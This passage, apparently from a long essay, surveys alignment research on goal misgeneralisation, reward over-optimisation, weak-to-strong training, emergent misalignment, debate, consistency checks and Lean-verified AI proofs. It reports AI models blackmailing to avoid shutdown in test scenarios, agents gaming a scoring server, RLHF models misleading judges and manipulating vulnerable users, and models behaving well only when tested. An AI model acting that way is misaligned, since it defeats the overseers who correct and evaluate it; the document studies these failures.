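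These experiments were small, and the researchers knew what trick to look for, so the results show that the method can work but not that it would contain a much more capable system. The method also does nothing to prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as giving an answer that looks right to the overseer but isn't.

The main drawback of MONA is that it brings back human prejudgement. If the overseer can't see why a step is useful, the system won't learn to take it, even if it would have produced an excellent result. Silver and Sutton want to remove this limit. Byrnes thinks it makes MONA too restrictive, and he expects that really powerful AI will need long-term goals, though he regrets this. He describes creative plans that people don't understand as good for capability and bad for safety.

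How much developers lose by using MONA depends on the domain. In case (a), MONA could rule out the equivalent of move 37, even though a reliable verifier would have made the move safe to try. In case (b), developers lose less, because nobody can wait thirty years to reward an AI for designing a safe drug, so someone has to judge the plan before the results are known. An overseer who approves only steps she understands will miss some good drugs, but she will also refuse to give patients a drug supported only by the system's prediction of a good result.

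## Experiments on whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations

Rewards and an overseer's approval can shape only what a system does during training. Developers have to hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations that training left out. Researchers can measure how often it does by training a system on one range of situations and testing it on another. Some systems fail these tests by becoming clumsy or confused. Others stay skilful but use their skill for the wrong purpose, which is potentially far more dangerous.

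### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a program to play it. The program got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right of the level, next to a wall.

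In the test, the researchers placed the coin at random. The program still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same actions, so the program could not learn from the reward which goal its designers meant. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, after training in which the right and wrong goals led to the same behaviour. Someone watching the fisherwoman before she bought her sonar faced a similar ambiguity, but the CoinRun program had received the correct reward throughout training.

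A program's success rate may not show whether it learned the intended goal. In a repeat of the experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, presumably because many coins lay on the way to the right. The small difference may only mean that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. One program learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases the researchers counted, although nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered. Another program earned rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though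 the extra keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the program much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for a program to find them anywhere. Training needed more variety in a maze game, where a program trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using that location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

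This remedy works only if developers know what to vary. The program in the 2023 experiment had practised on 100,000 different levels, but that variety didn't help because the coin was always in the same place. Planners of a Martian town would have to guess which things that always occur together on Earth will occur separately on Mars, just as the ventilator made it possible for a heartbeat to continue after brain function had stopped.

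### Rising scores and falling quality

Training itself can also cause a distribution shift. As a language model learns to get higher scores from a reward model, its answers become less like the ones people compared, which can lead to the over-optimisation that Lambert warns about.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then raised the scores that the small models gave to answers, using either reinforcement learning or "best of n", in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest.

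As optimisation increased, the true score rose at first and then fell. For best of n, it followed this formula closely:

gain in true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks one point above its starting value at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the divergence is 4 nats. Choosing the best of about 150 answers produces that much divergence. If optimisation continues to d = 4, or 16 nats, the gain disappears. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used d(α − β log d) instead, which also rises and then falls.

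Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then checked it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Ordinary noise doesn't easily explain the fall. Suppose each learned score is the true score plus an independent random error, and that the true scores and the errors follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer with a learned score two points above average will then have a true score about one point above average. Choosing answers with higher learned scores would always raise the true score, though by less than the learned score. A fall requires something else, such as errors that get worse as the answers become more unusual.

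Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, but beyond that, more comparisons improved the true score. Larger language models didn't over-optimise more than small ones. Penalising KL divergence was less useful than adding data, because it acted much like stopping the training early and didn't give a better true score for the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

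The same problem appears in newer methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits those methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) examined how far developers should let a model diverge with a given number of comparisons.

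Gao and colleagues could see where the peak was because their judge could keep scoring answers indefinitely and its scores were correct by definition. Developers of ordinary chatbots can approximate this by asking people to compare answers at intervals during training. In a domain without precedent, people's judgements may become unreliable at the same point as the reward model's scores, so developers might train past the peak without noticing.

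### Learning from a weaker teacher

If a system understands more than the people training it, some of their labels will be wrong, and nobody will know which ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem at OpenAI, with small language models standing in for people:

1. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels. Its performance is the weak score.
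2. The small model labelled new examples, including some incorrectly, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. This is the strong ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the difference the large model had made up despite its poor teacher:

share of the gap recovered = (result − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

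If the small model scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the large model scores 75 after learning from the small one, the share recovered is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A large model that only copied the small one would score 60, for a share of 0.

A large model can do better than its teacher because it has already learned a lot from its original training text. The labels may only need to show it which task to do, in the way that a poor chess player can explain to a grandmaster that the aim is checkmate. Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family:

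| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, including ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

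The chatbot result is the most worrying one for human-feedback training, because that training depends on the chatbot task. If the weak score were 60 and the ceiling 80, a large model that recovered 10% of the gap would score only 62.

Burns and colleagues found ways to improve some of these results. On the language questions, they rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when its teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, they improved results by using models of intermediate size, each of which taught the next. This second method gave only small improvements on the language questions in early tests, and none at predicting people's preferences.

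The large models also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When student and teacher differed greatly in ability, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but the researchers could identify the peak only by looking at the correct answers. Somewhat surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

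Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably know a great deal about how people think, so they may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate the errors of a small model. They are also concerned that the large models had read human writing in which people did these tasks well, so the teacher only had to bring out knowledge the models already had. No such writing exists in a domain without precedent. A model may have worked out the answers by itself, but they could be harder to bring out.

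Later research has also found that the teacher's quality matters. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that, in an image-recognition test, the share recovered fell steadily as the difference in ability between teacher and student grew. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the weak teacher must generalise well and its confidence must match its accuracy, and that the student shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long.

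The best recent result comes from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days refining earlier methods on a pair of small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days and recovered 97%. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on programming, neither of which they had worked on. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

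The 97% is less relevant to new domains than it looks. After each attempt, the agents could get a score from a server showing what share of the gap they had recovered, and the server needed the correct answers to calculate it. Some agents also found tricks that avoided learning from the teacher. One had the large model pick the most common answer to a mathematics problem, since that was usually right. Anthropic noticed and disqualified such entries. On Mars, there would be no answer key to guide the search for a good method or to show that a method was a trick.

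### When a narrow lesson spreads

Unlike the CoinRun program, which learned too little from its reward, language models can learn far more from narrow training than anyone intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the training data contained code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention.

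The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected. It also began giving alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who had had enough of her husband to hire a hitman. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. On a selected set of questions, the model gave such answers 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

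The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to use in a lesson. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers therefore suspect that a model learns from both the apparent intention behind an answer and its content. This fits the earlier finding that a model which cheated on programming tests misbehaved much less in other ways if it had permission to cheat.

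The effect doesn't depend on computer code, since other researchers produced it with bad medical advice and with reckless tips for extreme sports. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though a developer reading its training data would have found nothing wrong.

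However, Betley and colleagues found more of the bad behaviour when a question's format resembled the training data, for instance when they asked for the answer as code. Someone who tested such a model only with ordinary conversation could underestimate the problem.

Good behaviour can also carry over to new situations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the discussion of AI in a model's training text affects its behaviour. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on ordinary web text. They removed most discussion of AI from one version's data. They added invented articles, stories and textbook chapters to the data for two others, making up about 1% of the training text. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one version and badly for the other.

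The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a tempting but harmful one, such as secretly designing a successor to share the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the other 1,503 back to see whether the effect would carry over. The figures show how often each version chose the harmful action:

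| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Most of the improvement remained after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

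The stories of badly behaved AI had less consistent effects. They made no difference on the held-out questions. The model given these stories chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary model after the later training, perhaps because that training could target the bad behaviour more easily once the model represented it clearly. The evidence that good examples help is therefore stronger than the evidence that bad ones hurt.

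The held-out questions were similar to the others. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, and both used a two-choice format and covered the general subject of AI safety. Choosing an answer on a test is also easier than behaving well over a long task. In new domains, someone also has to know what good behaviour looks like before they can write stories about it. This is fairly easy for an AI that is tempted to deceive its developers, but much harder for one that has to divide up the first farmland on Mars.

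### Rules, reasons and examples

If a narrow lesson can change a model's whole character, teaching a rigid rule might be risky even when the rule is usually right. Anthropic gives this as one reason *Claude's Constitution* mostly favours good judgement and explained principles. The constitution's example is a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude had to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the user, Claude might conclude that it is the kind of AI that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The constitution still has a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties.

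The other reason concerns unforeseen cases, and Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue both sides in *Model Spec Midtraining*. One argument is that a model that knows why a rule exists can use that reason to work out what to do where the rule doesn't apply, while a model that knows only the rule has no such guidance. The opposing argument is that principles may be too vague to restrain a model in strange circumstances, and a long list of explicit rules might cover more of those circumstances.

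Li and colleagues first showed that explanations can determine which goal a model learns from examples that are ambiguous, like the coin in CoinRun. They trained one copy of a small language model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie, by the value of affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American things. Both copies then received identical training on the preferences themselves. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

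A harder test put models in charge of a company's email, which contained evidence that they might soon be replaced, and gave them a chance to do something harmful to prevent it. Without the new training, two models misbehaved in 68% and 54% of cases. Training on examples of good conversations with written reasoning reduced these rates to 48% and 14%. Training on explanatory documents before the examples reduced them to 5% and 7%. With many more of these examples, one of the models did about equally well without the documents.

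Li and colleagues compared rules with reasons by writing three guides based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second in length. Explanations and subrules both improved behaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify something harmful. In one model, explanations reduced this from 20% of cases to 2%, while subrules reduced it to 12%.

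This gives some support to Anthropic's preference, but it doesn't show that principles beat detailed rules overall. The comparison also used a known kind of dilemma, and subrules should work best on dilemmas their writers can foresee. A fairer test for new domains would use situations that nobody foresaw when writing either guide.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model on examples of ethical behaviour with training it on examples that also include the reasons for that behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional situations in which it could do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons for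 declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

They then tried examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These were much less like the test, where the AI faced the dilemma itself, but they worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large. The resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour.

The reasons given in the examples may not account for all of the improvement. The instructions that produced the better examples also told the AI to be honest and to respect human oversight, and the advice examples depended heavily on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The quality of the answers may matter as much as the explanations in them. Both studies came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so it would be useful for researchers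 elsewhere to repeat them.

Kutasov and colleagues warn about training on examples that resemble the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model then almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score on blackmail mainly showed that Anthropic had taught it to pass that kind of test.

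### Options that nobody can safely test

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the new situations and already knew what good behaviour would be. Langosco and colleagues knew that the program should get the coin, and Burns and colleagues had the correct labels. People facing a domain without precedent may have neither advantage. Some situations are also too dangerous to use as tests, even if everyone agrees on the right behaviour.

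Developers can directly test whether an AI would seize power only by giving it a real chance to succeed. If it takes that chance, they can't correct the mistake and try again. They therefore have to train and test it in safe situations and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Safe situations also become rarer as AI systems become more capable. For instance, an AI that is very good at manipulating people might be dangerous even to talk to.

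Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers have also got some complicated projects right at the first dangerous attempt, including the Moon landing. An AI only has to behave well in the situations it will meet, not in every imaginable one. Developers can also study similar changes where mistakes are harmless. If an AI behaves well the first time it has a dangerous option, that is some evidence that their methods work.

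Consistent success across many kinds of change would be better evidence that trained behaviour carries over than success on many similar tests. As with randomly chosen requirements, passing tests of many randomly chosen kinds of change would be good evidence that few other kinds would make a system misbehave. Ten thousand tests that all moved the coin would give very little evidence about how the system would respond to other changes.

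But the sample also has to represent the situations the system will face, and it can't include a real opportunity to seize power. Safe tests alone can't show whether such an opportunity resembles them in every way that affects the system's behaviour. They are even less informative if the system can recognise a test and behaves well only because it expects to be caught otherwise. Carlsmith therefore treats preventing this kind of deception as a separate step, which has to succeed before developers can learn much from good behaviour in safe situations.

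Carlsmith's comparison with Bob has a similar limit. We can trust a friend partly because he is human, and we know much more about how people behave when they get new opportunities than about how AI systems do. But developers can test an AI in far more situations than anyone could arrange for a friend, and they can repeat each test with small changes to see what made the difference. Carlsmith thinks this could make up for much of our inexperience with AI.

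Even the safe tests are useful only if developers can tell good behaviour from bad. An AI might take a long series of complicated actions in a field its developers barely understand, or give an answer they can't check. If they unknowingly reward it for lies or tricks, training may give it the motives they were trying to prevent.

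## Experiments on judging answers that no one knows

Developers sometimes have to decide whether to trust or reward an answer that they can't compare with a known result. Researchers have studied how well people do this, mostly with questions whose answers someone else knows. They have also tried checks that need no answer key, such as looking for contradictions between a system's answers or having a computer verify a proof. These checks catch only some kinds of mistakes.

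### Judges who know less than the model

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested practising on language models that knew more about a subject than some people but less than others. A model might know more medicine than most of its users, for instance, but less than a good doctor. In the design she called *sandwiching*, researchers place the model between the two groups of people:

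1. People without medical training supervise the model, using a method the researchers want to test.
2. Doctors stay out of the training completely, and so does any data they have produced.
3. Once training is over, doctors judge the model's answers. Their verdicts show how close the untrained supervisors came to getting expert advice out of it.

Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the untrained people in their experiments on learning from a weak teacher. When the judges are human, researchers often create the less capable group by giving people too little time or withholding a document they need.

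Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People consulted an unreliable chatbot while answering hard exam questions and questions about stories they had little time to read. They did better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it. So people can get useful information from a source they know they can't fully trust.

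Cotra hoped that methods that worked in many such sandwiches would have a good chance of still working once models knew more than every expert. One critic replied that people have faced this problem for centuries. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, she doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. The critic expected an owner who was also a legal expert to usually get a much better contract. Another critic pointed out that people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice. In case (c) they don't, so researchers wouldn't know whom to choose as the experts.

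### Two AIs on opposite sides

Debate is the best-known method for helping the less informed judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, each attacking the other's case, and a person decides who won. The proposal rests on the hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one. A judge who can't assess a whole argument might still be able to assess the one step the debaters end up disagreeing about.

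Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short arguments for the right and wrong answers to hard reading questions, but the arguments didn't make their answers more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges who followed a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help.

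In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman, Sheriff Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who already had strong opinions on claims about Covid-19. Some judges followed a debate between two AIs, and others consulted a single AI adviser. Debate made the judges 10% more accurate overall. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical judges. Debate therefore seems to help people who start out wrong, but by less, which matters in a new domain, where everyone may start out wrong.

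The 88% result also depended on debaters being able to quote from the story. Software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some facts that neither side could fake. No such text exists for the effects of a drug over the next thirty years. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges. Debate did better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

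Barnes described a further difficulty in *Debate Update* (2020). A dishonest debater can make a long argument with a mistake that neither side can find. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, and the honest debater knows that one is wrong but not which. If it attacks a step at random, it has a 1% chance of choosing the flawed one. Otherwise the judge will examine a sound step and probably side with the dishonest debater.

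### When training makes mistakes more convincing

If people can't tell which answers are right, training on human feedback may reward a model for becoming more persuasive instead of more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect. Their judges had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's work was correct. The model either answered questions about a long passage or wrote a program.

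After the training, the judges accepted more answers, but the models had not improved at either task. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 points for programming. The reading model had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests judges tried but failed others.

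Critics who reviewed the paper's code argue that bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They report that the effect did not appear when they corrected one of the experiments. The exact figures are therefore doubtful estimates of what ordinary training does. But other research suggests that the incentive is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were easy to manipulate. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

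In all these experiments with real judges, the researchers needed to know the answers. They had the full passages, thorough tests for the programs, and accepted answers to the questions about Covid-19. Without an answer key, Wen and colleagues would have seen only that approval had gone up, which would have looked like success.

Comparing judges with one another can't replace checking their answers against an answer key. Two judges of yes-or-no questions would agree 90.5% of the time if each was right 95% of the time and their mistakes were independent. They could also agree that often if they shared a mistaken theory that made both wrong on half the questions.

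### Looking for contradictions

We can find some mistakes without an answer key by checking whether a system's answers can all be true. If a system gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, we know before the event that at least one forecast is wrong. A gambler could exploit the error by selling the system two tickets at the prices its forecasts imply, 60p for one that pays £1 if the event happens and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. She would receive £1.10, pay out £1 whatever happens, and keep 10p.

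Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr (2023) tried checks of this kind in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They found contradictions in three very different areas:

- A strong chess program gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules.
- GPT-4 forecast that a sporting record would get worse at some point, though a record can only stay the same or improve.
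- An AI that decided on bail granted it to a defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to his record.

The chess example is especially useful because the program was probably far better at chess than anyone who could have checked its evaluations. The researchers could test it without knowing who was winning, since they knew that the two positions must have the same value.

Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance will never contradict himself about an event and its negation, but his forecasts are useless. A consistent forecaster can also be worse than an inconsistent one. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its negation 50%, as above, and another gives them 10% and 90%. If the event happens, the first was off by 40 and 50 points, and the second by 90 points both times.

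In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measured contradictions by how much a gambler could earn from them. They found that forecasting systems with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate once the real results came in. But the questions were of a familiar sort. A system that had misunderstood something basic about Mars could be wrong about everything there without contradicting itself.

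Consistency helps even less with the value gap. A utilitarian and a strict defender of individual rights could each give consistent answers about how the Martian town should share its air and still disagree. Checks can show that a proposed charter treats two identical cases differently, but someone has to decide which cases count as identical.

### Waiting for the result

Forecasts eventually get an answer key from the world. *ForecastBench* (Karger and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of this by asking AI systems only about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have read the answers in its training data. Researchers usually score a forecast with the Brier score:

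(forecast probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Over many questions, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting what she believes.

The method needs many events, especially when the events are rare. Suppose a system gives each of 400 independent possible accidents a 1% chance, and the true chance is 2%. We would expect eight accidents instead of the four the system predicts. Eight is only about two standard deviations above four, so 400 forecasts would barely reveal that the system had underestimated the danger by half, and developers of the first Martian settlement would have far fewer cases to observe.

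In case (b), developers can score a drug-safety system on its one-year forecasts and hope that its thirty-year forecasts are as good. This is reasonable if the same processes cause early and late harm, but it fails if the late harm has a cause that leaves no trace in the first year.

### Unsolved questions as tests

Questions that nobody has answered seem like the most direct test of whether a system can go beyond the human record. *UQ* contains 500 of them, taken from Stack Exchange. Other AI models screen each answer for errors, and people examine the ones that pass. The screening relies on models being better at spotting a bad answer than at producing a good one. When Nie and colleagues released the test in 2025, the best model passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and people had confirmed that some of those answers were right. The 15% measures how often the model's answers passed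 other models' checks, which may be higher than how often they were correct.

Mathematics has unsolved questions whose answers are easier to confirm. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and in September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published results on a set of 68 as part of its FrontierMath tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some of the problems could be beyond any method available today and some may have no proof at all. The two solutions show that the system can do something new, but the results give little indication of how close it came to solving the other 66.

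A question listed as open may also have been answered already. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, claimed GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

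Test designers can avoid this by using problems whose solutions only the authors know. First Proof, a set of ten research problems, included at least two that had been open for years before the experts who set them solved them. Marking was still slow, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Tests of this kind also use up their supply of problems, because a problem no longer qualifies once it is solved. Some mathematicians object to such tests for other reasons. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton said in September 2026 that it did not approve of companies testing closed models on difficult research problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

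### Proofs that a computer can check

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) notes that they form 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

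Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Checking a result with it works roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, where every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean breaks the proof down into elementary steps. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.
4. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. It can also list the axioms that the proof uses, which exposes any gap that the writer filled with a placeholder.

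A proof checker can verify a proof that nobody understands. Its core program is small enough for people to inspect, and it checks the millionth step as strictly as the first. A persuasive style has no effect on it. Proof checkers provide the strongest check available for answers beyond human ability, which is also why developers use them to train models.

But Lean confirms only the statement that someone typed, which might differ from the one they meant. For instance, Lean's whole numbers stop at zero, so it calculates 2 − 3 as 0 unless the writer specifies a type of number that can be negative. Suppose a mathematician asks whether two different numbers can have a difference of zero. They can't, but if she forgets to specify such a type, Lean will accept 2 and 3 as an example.

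Experts make such mistakes fairly often. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then searched for errors, and 11 of the 50 translations turned out to be wrong. In another seven cases the translation was faithful, but the original paper had left out an assumption (usually a trivial one) without which the theorem was false. A larger collection of 3,604 statements has needed 511 corrections.

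A person therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, and confirm that it says what was intended. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use every day has a sound mathematical basis. The proof runs to about a million lines of Lean and 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked the Lean version against the problem and said in November that they were satisfied it matched, although they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

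The written proof and the Lean proof can also differ from each other. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked ChatGPT to translate a proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The statement is true, but the original proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, so Lean's acceptance of it did not confirm the original argument.

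Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper claims an estimate that needs information about four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five, so the Lean version proves slightly less and takes a different route. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

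Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can always translate ordinary mathematical language faithfully. By their measure, the task is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in general. Like the impossibility theorems about new domains, this result concerns the worst case, and most sentences in most papers are probably clear enough to translate.

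The mismatch matters to people who want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere, because they need a correct explanation and Lean doesn't check the explanation. Anyone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can rely on Lean.

### What reviewers found in the manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. It had broken an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Some of these needed repairs to a proof or a corrected claim, and one had an outdated citation, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains. (*Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a sceptical paper on one group of the results, counts 12 corrections.)

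Three withdrawals and 14 revisions amount to about 2.4% of the manuscripts. This is a minimum, since it includes only problems found almost immediately. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026).

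Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Readers who see only the successes can't estimate what share of them are wrong. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and produces 300 correct proofs and 3,700 wrong ones. A review process that keeps every correct proof and rejects 98% of the wrong ones would still let through 74 wrong proofs, so about a fifth of the published proofs would be wrong.

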